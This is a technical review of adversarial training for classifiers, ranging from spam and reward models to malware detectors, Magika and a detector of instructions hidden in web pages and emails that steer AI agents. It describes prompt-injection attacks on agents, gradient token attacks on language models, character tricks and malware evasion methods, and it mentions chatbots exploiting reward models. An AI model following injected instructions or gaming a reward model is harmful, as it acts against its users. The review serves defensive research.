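Adversarial training cut the success rate of newly worded sentence attacks from 33.4% to 3.4%. For unseen character tricks and new padding, the success rate fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Training on one kind of sentence attack protected nearly as well against the other, so the model apparently learned to discount any sentence that names an option.

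Character noise was hard to defend against even when the model had trained on it. Training Laya on character noise alone lowered the success rate of those attacks by 5.8 points and that of unseen character tricks by 3.7 points. Salman and colleagues, by contrast, recovered all the performance that their spam filter had lost to look-alike letters. This is probably because Laya's task depended on the content of the damaged text, while the spam filter only had to detect that something was odd. In an unhardened version of Laya, the damage closely followed the number of extra tokens that an edit produced, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 16 kinds of edit. Inserting an invisible space after every character made that version fail on 72% of the inputs it had previously answered correctly.

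The 3.4% is an average over fixed attack texts, but a real attacker can try several. Khan and P simulated an attacker who tries 34 held-out texts on each item and keeps the best. Against the hardened model, a single text succeeded 5% of the time on average, and the best of 34 succeeded 58% of the time. The hardening therefore mostly protected against an attacker with only one attempt. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points, though the uncertainty interval includes zero, and each hardened version comes from a single training run.

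### Swapped tokens and inserted sentences

Tamber and colleagues found a similar divide in models that give texts a score instead of a label. They studied retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which rate chatbot answers. Success is clearly defined for an attack on such a model, for example as getting an irrelevant passage ranked first.

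One training method adds a penalty only when an altered text scores higher than its original. The penalty is proportional to the square of the increase, so an increase of 0.5 adds a quarter as much as an increase of 1.

The token and word attacks edited irrelevant passages until one ranked first. Each search could take up to 512 steps and score 256 versions per step, up to 131,072 in all. The table shows the results for rerankers, with the average number of edits in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 edits.

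| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Typos and word edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% |
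| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% |

Training on token swaps or typos gave no protection against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made token-swap attacks slightly easier. Training on both, along with shifts in embedding space, worked well against both. A trainer who knows that both kinds of attack are possible should therefore train on both.

Tamber and colleagues counted an attack as successful if inserting an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score at all, and their training penalises such increases. The inserted-sentence figures therefore don't show how often an inserted sentence would mislead someone using the search engine. A stricter test copied the search query into an irrelevant passage and required that passage to rank first. Attack success on this test fell from 3.08% to 0.03% after training on inserted text.

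Adversarial training on token swaps barely lowered the success rate of token-swap attacks, and most still succeeded, but the average gradient-guided attack needed 178 edits instead of 62. Whether this helps depends on which edits an attacker can make. These attacks did not have to preserve meaning, because an irrelevant passage stays irrelevant even if the edits make it unreadable. A spam message has to remain an understandable offer, and 178 edits would probably make it incomprehensible. The number of edits a tester allows should therefore match the application.

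Some of the training also improved ordinary performance. With the combined method, average ranking quality on a 100-point scale rose from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers and from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers. Reward models fell from 63.3 to 62.9. Transfer also depended on the kind of model. In reward models, training on inserted sentences did protect against typos and word edits, raising the average number of edits from 98 to 163.

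Tamber and colleagues then tested the reward models against an attacker that adapts throughout training, a chatbot that is trained to get high ratings and tends to find answers the reward model overrates. They trained chatbots with ordinary and hardened reward models and had another language model judge the answers. The judge preferred the chatbot trained with the hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The advantage was modest but statistically significant.

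### Retraining against new trigger phrases

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* retrained a film review classifier in rounds. In each round, it searched for three-word phrases that made the classifier label negative reviews as positive, added these phrases to the start of training reviews, and retrained the classifier for up to five epochs.

Before hardening, the classifier's accuracy was 82.5% on clean inputs and 3.0% with the trigger phrases. After 100 rounds of hardening, which took about two hours, accuracy under attack rose to 48.8%, closing 58% of the gap, and clean accuracy rose to 83.9%. The abstract gives an improvement from 12% to 48%, but the 12% comes from a different experiment in the paper.

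The researchers got this result by training only on reviews with triggers. When they mixed in the original reviews, accuracy under attack reached only 32.9%, and clean accuracy dropped to between 78% and 79%. They suggest that the triggers made the training data more varied. Shorter training helped much less, with the best of several settings reaching only 23.1% after 20 rounds.

Two features of the test make the gain hard to interpret. The test measures accuracy only on negative reviews, the class under attack. A classifier that answered "negative" more often would score better with and without triggers, and the paper does not report how the hardened classifier handled positive reviews. The paper's search also produces phrases such as "wondrously radiant vitality". A review that begins this way is no longer clearly negative, so some of the remaining answers counted as errors may be correct.

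### Larger models and larger budgets

The gap might also shrink as classifiers grow. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this on Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on tasks such as spam detection and judging film reviews, then attacked them by adding tokens to the end of each text. The strongest attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to find promising tokens, as HotFlip does.

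Increasing model size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded on almost all texts against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used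 more computation in total.

Robustness carried over to similar attacks. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that needs no gradient. Training on random tokens protected less against GCG, lowering its success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models and by less on larger ones.

The position of the added tokens also mattered. All the training examples had them at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues placed them nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost much of it. With the tokens at the start, no model was reliably robust. This last test took a lot of compute and ran only once per model, but it suggests that training only on additions at the end of a message may not protect against additions at the start. Varying the position during training is an obvious remedy, though Howe and colleagues did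 not test it.

They also tested which side gains an advantage when both use more computation. For each model size, they measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more for adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the slope of this line was below 1 for every size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the training computation would force the attacker to use only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much to keep the 2% success rate. An attacker who also doubled computation would therefore have more than enough to reach that rate.

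The same amount of adversarial training makes larger models take more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they measured. When the attacker used a method or position that was not part of training, further adversarial training raised the compute needed for an attack by less.

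### Numerical perturbations or paraphrases

Real text attacks are slow to generate, so it matters whether faster substitutes train a classifier equally well. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, compared the two for training a detector that protects AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools. An attacker can hide an instruction, such as one to send money, in a web page or email that the agent reads. The detector checks each sentence and removes those it classifies as malicious.

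A fixed language model turns each sentence into 2,048 numbers. Half represent the sentence alone, and the other half represent how the embedding of the user's request and the surrounding text changes when the sentence is included. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the sentence, and only this network is trained.

For the faster method, Liu and colleagues shifted the numbers for each malicious sentence in the direction that raises the loss, by at most a quarter of their average size. For the slower one, a language model wrote paraphrases in seven styles, without access to the detector. They minimised

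α · (loss on adversarial examples) + (1 − α) · (loss on original examples)

and tried values of α from 0.001 to 0.4. They tested each detector on two collections of agent tasks. In these tests, another language model rewrote the malicious instructions up to six times, using the outcome of each attempt as feedback. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed without an attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded:

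| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Shifted numbers, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Shifted numbers, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
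| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The detector provides most of the protection even without adversarial training. Adversarial training stops many of the remaining attacks, but the agent completes fewer tasks because the detector deletes more harmless sentences. On AgentDojo, paraphrase training stopped every attack but lowered task completion by 16 points. On AgentDyn, which has more complicated tasks, the same setting left the agent almost useless. Some of that drop may be chance, because the figures for ordinary training appear to come from one run, while the others are averages over three.

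The two kinds of training examples gave nearly the same results, although the shifted numbers need not correspond to any sentence. In the text experiment of Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, training on quickly generated typos hardly protected against synonym swaps. The difference may arise partly because Liu and colleagues shift the numbers that the small network reads, so each training example tests its decision directly. A typo affects a classifier's decision only through the tokeniser, and it moves the text in a different direction from a synonym.

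Liu and colleagues also checked whether lowering the detector's threshold would work as well as adversarial training. On AgentDyn, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 cut successful attacks from 8.6% to 6.9% and completed tasks from 36.7% to 18.3%. Paraphrase training with α = 0.01 allowed slightly fewer successful attacks than the lower threshold, and the agent completed 26.1% of the tasks, so adversarial training did more than move the threshold.

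The right value of α varied with the kind of task. For banking tasks, adversarial training lowered attack success with almost no loss in task completion. For tasks on the software platform GitHub, it substantially reduced task completion and stopped few additional attacks. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each deployment on validation data that resembles its real tasks.

### Generated domain names

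The question of whether training on generated attacks prepares a classifier for unseen ones is older than most of this work. Some malware finds the server that controls it by using a domain generation algorithm, a formula that produces hundreds or thousands of web addresses a day. The attacker needs to register only one of them, so a defender has to block them all. Defenders use classifiers to try to recognise these addresses from their spelling.

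Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, trained a generative adversarial network to produce domain names that resemble those of popular websites. The network produced names such as "laner" and "firiaps". These names fall outside this report's definition of an adversarial example because they are not altered versions of existing inputs. Their true label is still clear, since an algorithm made them.

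They then trained a random forest on popular domain names and on 10,000 names from each of eleven algorithms, including their own. Although it had trained on names from their own algorithm, it caught only 48% of new ones, compared with 85% to 100% of names from each of the other ten.

To test whether the generated names help against other malware, Anderson and colleagues left one family of algorithms out of training at a time and added 10,000 generated names. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, detection of the missing family rose by four points for three families and by one point for another, fell by two or three points for two, and stayed the same for the other four. The paper reports that average detection rose from 68% to 70%, but the figures for the ten families average 82% before and 83% after, so the gain is one or two points.

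Later work on domain names often used adversarial training without testing it against unseen attacks. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) lists three such studies from 2021 to 2023. Its own evaluation divides 32 white-box attacks into groups and leaves each group out of training once to test on it.

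## Whether adversarial training closes the gap for malware and network classifiers

McFadden and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the success rate of a strong attack on Android malware detectors from nearly 100% to about 10%. The success rate was 91% when the attacker had twice as many modifications to choose from as the defender had trained against. Researchers working on Windows malware and on file-type recognition found similar limits when they tested changes that the training had left out.

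### An attacker that learns

Most attacks described so far start a new search for each file. McFadden and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their agent, REPLICANT, takes in an app's features, picks a modification from its capability set and records how the features change. It learns a policy, a rule that gives each modification a probability based on the app's current features. The policy also works on apps the agent has never seen.

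The black-box version has access only to the detector's labels. At each step, the policy either modifies the app again or submits it. It receives 100 points for evading the detector and loses one for each modification and each detection, so it learns to evade with few of either. It trains on a surrogate, then attacks the real target with at most 20 queries per app. Averaged over all combinations of surrogate and target, it evaded the target on 78.8% of apps. When the researchers instead submitted apps that had fooled the surrogate without changing them further, only 43.3% evaded the target. A defender who replays stored adversarial examples may therefore badly underestimate an attacker who can adapt to the detector's labels.

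For adversarial training, they used a white-box version. Its reward for each modification is

5 × (malware score before the modification − malware score after it)

The training had 15 rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a new policy against the current detector and collected every version of an app that evaded it during the policy's training. They added the distinct versions to the training data and retrained the detector. Hardened detectors are more difficult to evade, so with a fixed amount of policy training, the number of new examples fell sharply after five rounds. Doubling the number of policy updates every five rounds prevented this drop.

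For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with APG, the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which adds code fragments in order of how much they lower the malware score. Both attacks had white-box access and chose from the same fragments of harmless apps. The seven detectors were two linear models, a random forest and four neural networks, all reading 10,000 yes/no features. They learned from apps published in 2021 or 2022 and faced malware from the following two years. The table shows the attack success rate after 15 rounds:

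| Detector | REPLICANT attacks, trained on REPLICANT | REPLICANT attacks, trained on APG | APG attacks, trained on REPLICANT | APG attacks, trained on APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100% |
| Linear with capped weights (SecSVM) | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
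| Neural network (RAMDA) | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| Neural network (HCC) | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| Neural network (DRMD) | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Average | 9.9% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 35.6% |

In a longer test described below, white-box policies evaded the undefended detectors 99.9% of the time. Relative to that figure, training on REPLICANT closed about 90% of the gap that REPLICANT opened. It also protected against APG, a held-out attack. Training on APG gave much less protection against REPLICANT.

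The results behind these averages varied widely between detectors. Training on APG did not help the plain linear model, which APG still fooled every time. Excluding that model lowers the average from 35.6% to 24.9%. HCC remained vulnerable whichever attack it was trained on, and APG still succeeded against it about half the time. A training method with a good average may therefore fail on a particular detector.

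### Why varied examples protect better

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. APG always produces the same result for a given app and detector, so each round of training concentrates on a small part of the capability set. A learning agent chooses its modifications partly at random, and because the researchers kept every successful evasion, the detector was trained on inefficient early ones as well as efficient later ones.

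Suppose any two of ten available fragments together hide a certain app, which makes 45 possible pairs. If each greedy attack finds one pair, and the detector learns to recognise only that pair, 15 rounds cover at most 15 of the 45. An agent that tries many combinations in every round can cover most of them early on. Real detectors generalise beyond their training examples, but the same problem applies.

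However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because REPLICANT is also the stronger attack and may have supplied more training examples than APG. Still, varied training examples also worked best in the earlier results from Al-Dujaili and colleagues and from *Phantomware*.

Adversarial training lowered the detectors' average F1 score on ordinary apps. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malware caught and the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month after training, the average was 80.4 for the undefended detectors, 77.3 after training on APG and 74.8 after training on REPLICANT. Most of the loss came from two detectors. SecSVM, which caps its weights to make evasion harder, fell from 78.7 to 60.8, and DRMD fell from 76.8 to 65.9. The random forest lost only 1.5 points and ended up the most robust of the seven.

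Over three years, hardening slightly improved the average F1 score, from 26.7 to 29.5. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered apps prepared the detectors for some of the later malware. But with average scores below 30, none of these detectors would be much use after three years without updates.

### When the attacker finds new modifications

APG was a new strategy, but it used the same fragments as the training attack. To test new fragments, McFadden and colleagues repeated the 15 rounds with half of the capability set. They then attacked the hardened detectors six times, starting with the fragments used in training and adding a tenth of the full set each time until the attacker had all of them.

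With the original half, REPLICANT succeeded on 8.7% of apps when detectors had been trained on REPLICANT and on 49.5% when they had been trained on APG. With the full set, it succeeded on 91.3% and 96.1%. Training on REPLICANT's more varied examples gave better protection at every stage, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5. Adding the held-out half restored nearly all of the attacker's success, despite 15 rounds of adversarial training.

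A likely reason is that adversarial training only corrects the features that the training attack exploits. In the earlier linear detector example, training shrank the weights of features that the attacker had added to look harmless. A feature that the training attack never added keeps its old weight, so an attacker who later finds a way to add it can still exploit it. The 9.9% figure is for a detector whose defender knows every modification the attacker can make.

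The experiment is a severe test because it doubles the attacker's options at once and lets the attacker train a new policy with full access to the detector. A real attacker might gain new modifications slowly and might not know which ones the defender has missed. The defender could also keep adding rounds of training as new modifications appear, as McFadden and colleagues recommend, but the experiment doesn't measure how many rounds each new modification would take.

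### Three years of updates

Defenders already update detectors to deal with drift. One common method is active learning, in which the detector picks out the new apps it is least sure about, people label them, and the detector retrains on them. McFadden and colleagues did this every month with 400 apps and compared it with adversarial training. They also tried a combination, in which each monthly update included one round of REPLICANT attacks on the newly collected malware. The table shows averages over the monthly tests between 2022 and 2024:

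| Detector | F1 score on unaltered apps | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates that include new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

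Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F1 score but left the detectors easy to evade. They also undid part of the earlier hardening, because the new labelled apps included no adversarial examples and retraining on them moved the decision boundary. Adding adversarial examples to each update prevented this loss of robustness and lowered the F1 score by only 0.8 points compared with ordinary updates. A team that hardens a detector once and then returns to its usual update schedule should expect the detector to become less robust over time.

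The attack success rates below 1% are too optimistic as a forecast because the attackers learned their policies at the start and never changed them, while the detectors kept learning. When a new white-box policy attacked the hardened detectors in the earlier test, it succeeded on 9.9% of apps, not 0.1%. Attackers would also keep looking for new modifications during those three years, but the experiment kept the capability set fixed. It shows that updates can preserve protection against an old attacker, but a fair test would train a new policy after every update.

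### Robustness to one attack and not another

Lucas, Pai and colleagues asked the same question earlier about detectors that read a program's raw bytes, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023). They trained on changes that had to keep the program working and also on changes that did not have to. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, this work and a 2024 follow-up showed that adversarial training protects effectively against three kinds of attack: changing or adding bytes that never run as code, replacing instructions with equivalent ones, and moving pieces of code elsewhere in the file. The follow-up's title refers to robust detectors "in hours, not months", which indicates how much computation the training had taken.

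Attackers have since turned to a program's control flow, the order in which its parts run. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested two attacks. MalGuise rearranges control flow while keeping the program's behaviour, and it needs no access to the detector beyond its score. The other attack was projected gradient descent, the white-box method used in FreeLB, applied here to pictures of programs.

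The detector in question, AdvDA, turns each Windows program into an image, and a network first trained on photographs extracts features from it. Each month it retrains on older labelled files and 500 newer ones, minimising

loss on old files + 0.5 × loss on new files + 0.02 × D

where D measures how well a second network can tell old files from new ones by their features. Keeping D small forces the detector to rely on features that old and new files share, so that what it learned from the old files still applies. This matters because 27% to 50% of the malware families in each month's data had not appeared in the previous one.

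To harden AdvDA, the researchers replaced some of its training files with attacked versions and left the rest of the procedure as it was. The gradient attack could change each pixel by up to 2 or up to 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. The table shows results for five monthly updates in 2024, with attack success averaged over false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%:

| Training | Gradient attack, 8 steps | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
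|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Gradient attack on old and new files, 2 steps | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Gradient attack on old and new files, 8 steps | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Robustness to one attack didn't transfer to the other. The gradient attack succeeded every time against detectors trained on MalGuise, as it did against the undefended detector. Training on the gradient attack left MalGuise's success rate between 10.2% and 15.0%, depending on the variant, about where it started. The gradient attack shifts every pixel slightly, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places, so training on one gives the detector few examples of the kind of change the other makes.

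The detector trained against changes of up to 2 brightness steps missed only 3.2% of malware altered by up to 2 steps, but 75.9% of malware altered by up to 8.

The test of transfer to MalGuise is limited because MalGuise did little damage to the image network even before adversarial training. The researchers think the network overlooks small local changes. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, which reads raw bytes. With a gap of 13 points and large variations from month to month, a partial benefit would be hard to detect. The gradient attack easily fools the detector, but it changes only the image, and nobody showed that a working program could produce the altered image. For a defender, closing the gap on MalGuise is therefore the more relevant result, even though it looks smaller.

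Training on new files alone closed 60% of that gap with almost no loss in detection. Including old files raised the figure to 75%, but the detector then caught only 31.3% of unaltered malware, and one update took 77 times as long as ordinary training. The researchers explain that the gradient attack alters old and new files in similar ways, so training on altered old files helps, but MalGuise's changes are specific to each program. The detector learned little about new attacks from altered copies of old malware, and those copies replaced the ordinary malware it needed to learn from.

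The detector trained on old and new files, in the last row of the table, has the lowest attack success rate against MalGuise, but it would catch only about 30% of malware under that attack. The undefended detector would catch about 61%, and the one trained only on new files about 66%. These figures are rough because the researchers attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors had caught. For some months and thresholds, that left as few as 54 files, all relatively easy to detect.

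### Network traffic

Records of network connections are faster to alter than programs, but an altered record can stop describing an attack. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) gives the example of a short burst of requests meant to overload a server. Raising the record's shortest gap between packets above its longest gap makes the record impossible. A moderate increase leaves the record possible, but the requests may then arrive too slowly to overload the server.

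The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method, or A2PM, tries to avoid both mistakes. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, designed it to record, for each kind of attack, the range of every numerical feature and the combinations of categories that occur together. It then changes a number by

(largest recorded value − smallest recorded value) × r

where r is a random number between 0.1 and 0.3. For a feature that ranges from 0 to 1,000, the change is between 100 and 300, up or down, and the method cuts off anything outside the range. It replaces categories only with combinations already found in that kind of attack, and keeps features such as the port and protocol fixed. Two methods designed for images, which have no such rules, assigned a single connection two contradictory states at once.

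The researchers used single-round adversarial training, adding one altered copy of every malicious record to the training data. This lengthened training by only seconds. They then attacked the classifiers for up to 50 rounds, trying further random changes on records that had not yet evaded detection.

On office network traffic, when the attack tried to make malicious records look harmless, the ordinary random forest lost about 33 percentage points of accuracy in the first round and misclassified most records by the end. The retrained forest kept its original accuracy of 99.91% throughout. On traffic from household and industrial internet-of-things devices, the ordinary forest stayed at about 86% accuracy and the retrained one stayed above 99%. A neural network also improved with retraining but still missed many altered records. When the attack could aim for any wrong category, such as making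 one kind of network attack look like another, retraining made little difference on the device data.

The 2023 study repeated the test with four detectors based on decision trees and up to 30 attempts per record. On one dataset of device traffic, the attack reduced one detector's accuracy to 26.04% and another's to 34.31%. After retraining, three of the four stayed above 97%. The fourth, an isolation forest, which looks for unusual records without using labels, had been below 85% even on unaltered traffic. Vitorino (2023), in *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, reports that retrained models also still performed well on ordinary traffic from such devices.

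These are the best results in this section, but they come from the easiest tests. The same generator produced the training examples and the attacks, so no attack was held out. The attack also makes random changes within recorded ranges, much like the random baseline in the study by Alhajjar and colleagues, which gives an advantage to a classifier trained on random values from those ranges. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) also uses A2PM for both training and testing, so its results would have the same limitation.

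The accuracy figures exclude harmless traffic, so they don't measure false alarms. False alarms are almost impossible to measure on the second collection of device traffic anyway, because only 477 of its 668,522 records are harmless, and about 143 of those were in the test data. Each false alarm changes the rate by 0.7 percentage points, which is too coarse for a network that carries millions of connections a day.

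Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet experiment provides slightly stronger evidence, because training on one attack protected fully against a different one. This suggests network classifiers may depend on fewer exploitable features than malware detectors do. Neither group tested attacks that made changes outside the rules used in training, and the Android detectors failed against attacks of that kind.

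### More changed bytes than in training

Gmail's malware scanning uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type, then passes the attachment to a scanner specialised in that type. If Magika gets the type wrong, malware may go to a scanner that isn't designed to catch it. Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail used the same version, so attackers had white-box access. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. They then looked for a defence, with Google's permission.

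One defense was to keep the production model private and leave a different one public, so that an attacker would have to train surrogates. The simplest way to make the two models differ was to retrain from a new random starting point. This cut the success rate of attacks that changed 10 bytes to 35%, compared with about 90% for an attacker who had the parameters. But attackers who trained several surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them recovered most of the lost success rate.

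For adversarial training, Nasr and colleagues altered up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes of the files in each training batch. They then tested on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 file types that Magika recognised. The model resisted attacks that changed no more bytes than the training limit, but attacks that changed more succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% without adversarial training to 97% with the 10-byte limit and below 90% with the 15-byte limit.

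A limit of 10 or 15 bytes doesn't really restrict attackers, who can change more bytes if 15 aren't enough. They could also repeat the adversarial training on their own surrogate models. For these reasons, and because accuracy dropped, the researchers did not pursue adversarial training further.

Their experiment may understate what adversarial training can do, because the adversarial examples came from attacks on the public model, which stayed the same throughout. This suits a test of whether attacks transfer from the public model to the private one, but it trains the private model less against its own weaknesses. The researchers also chose the final version by its accuracy on the test files, which tends to inflate the reported accuracy slightly.

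### A secret key in front of the classifier

Nasr and colleagues next tried to make the public and private models differ more. They had the private model read different parts of the file, but an attacker with up to about 4,000 surrogates, each reading slightly different parts, still raised the success rate above 90%. They also trained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, but this became less effective as the attacker trained more surrogates. In both cases there were so few plausible private models that the attacker could imitate enough of them.

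The defence Google adopted uses a secret key to make that number much larger. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, or 96 blocks. The private model applies one round of AES to each block with the key, and trains and classifies on the scrambled blocks. An attacker without the key can't tell how a given change to the file will alter the classifier's input.

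The number of encryption rounds is a compromise, because full encryption would scramble a whole block whenever a single bit changed, leaving the network no patterns to learn. Accuracy fell considerably as the researchers added rounds, and it also fell when they made each block depend on the one before. One round preserved most of the accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

In the test, the attacker had 512 surrogate models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded on only 20% of files. Some of those successes may be ordinary classification errors, since changing many bytes at random can also cause a mistake.

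This result can't be compared directly with 90% success at 13 bytes, because the attacker in the 13-byte result had the model's parameters. The keyed model still has adversarial examples, and the key only makes them harder to find from outside. An attacker who obtained the key and the parameters could search for them as before. An attacker who can submit many files and observe the answers can also do better than one who relies on surrogates, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. Tests of such a defence should therefore also report, at least, results for an attacker with the key and for one with a stated query budget. The defender also needs a plan for a leaked key, since replacing it means retraining the model.

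The method may not suit other classifiers. Nasr and colleagues think it works here because file types differ so much that the patterns remain after some scrambling. Telling malware from harmless programs of the same type depends on subtler differences, and they expect scrambling could reduce accuracy far more there.

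## Defences to add when a gap remains

Adversarial training left gaps where attackers used changes that the training had not included, such as look-alike letters in spam or new code fragments in Android apps. Some defences need no examples of the attack. A defender can clean the input before classifying it, build a classifier so that certain changes can't lower its score, or prove that no change within a stated limit alters the answer.

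### Cleaning up characters

Cleaning text before tokenisation can often undo attacks that use look-alike or invisible characters. Unicode normalisation, a standard procedure, replaces equivalent forms of a character with a single form. *Data interference* (2025) distinguishes canonical equivalents, which should always look the same (such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent), from compatibility equivalents, which share a meaning but may look different. *Stringalign* (2026) gives the example of a Gothic letter T, which compatibility normalisation turns into an ordinary "T" and canonical normalisation leaves unchanged.

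Neither kind changes the Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters. That takes a separate table of look-alikes.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how much detection clean-up restores in nine detectors of AI-written text, which face the same character changes as spam filters. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The clean-up deleted invisible characters, mapped look-alikes with a table of 47 pairs, then applied compatibility normalisation. After an attack with invisible characters, the clean-up restored 97% of the texts exactly, and every detector caught as many AI texts as before the attack. After an attack with look-alikes, detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Collapsing repeated spaces undid most of the damage from extra spaces.

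Clean-up also prevents false alarms. One detector flagged 98% of human texts that contained invisible characters, and 1% of them after clean-up.

A longer table of look-alikes can reverse more substitutions, but it can also rewrite more unaltered texts. Unicode's own list has 1,861 mappings to basic Latin characters. On Shill and Nandi's main collection, it reversed 99.9% of the attack's substitutions and rewrote 15.3% of the unaltered texts, while the 47-pair table reversed 99.3% and rewrote 2.8%. The full list raised false alarms for four of the nine detectors, and the short table raised them for none. On a second collection, however, the short table reversed only 61.8% of the substitutions, while the full list reversed 98.0%. A short table therefore works only if it contains the characters the attacker uses.

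All of these tests used English, and clean-up does more damage to text in other languages. A table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones turns the Russian word "сосна" (pine) into "cocнa", a mixture of two alphabets. Deleting every invisible character removes one that Persian spelling uses and another that joins the parts of some emoji. Stripping accents turns "José" into "Jose" and can delete vowel signs from Hindi. Even compatibility normalisation turns "10²" into "102".

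One compromise is to map look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. This catches "free" with one Cyrillic letter, but not "саре", which looks like "cape" but is entirely Cyrillic. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) measured how much information look-alike swaps can hide in a text. A strict check for mixed alphabets left 94% to 98% of that capacity in Latin text, so it rules out few of the possible swaps in English.

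### Cleaning at the right moment

A defender can clean the training texts, the texts the classifier meets in use, or both. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tried every combination on a detector of AI-written text. The table shows the share of AI texts it caught at a false alarm rate of 1%, on a test that included eleven kinds of attack:

| | Texts left as they are in use | Texts cleaned in use |
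|---|---|---|
| Trained on uncleaned texts | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Trained on cleaned texts | 79.48% | 94.52% |

One of the training collections already contained attacked copies of its texts. Cleaning turned many of these back into the originals, and removing duplicates then deleted 35.4% of the collection. This removed the model's training examples of altered characters, so it failed when such characters reached it in use. The evidence therefore favours training on uncleaned texts and cleaning only in use. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since three training runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.7 points.

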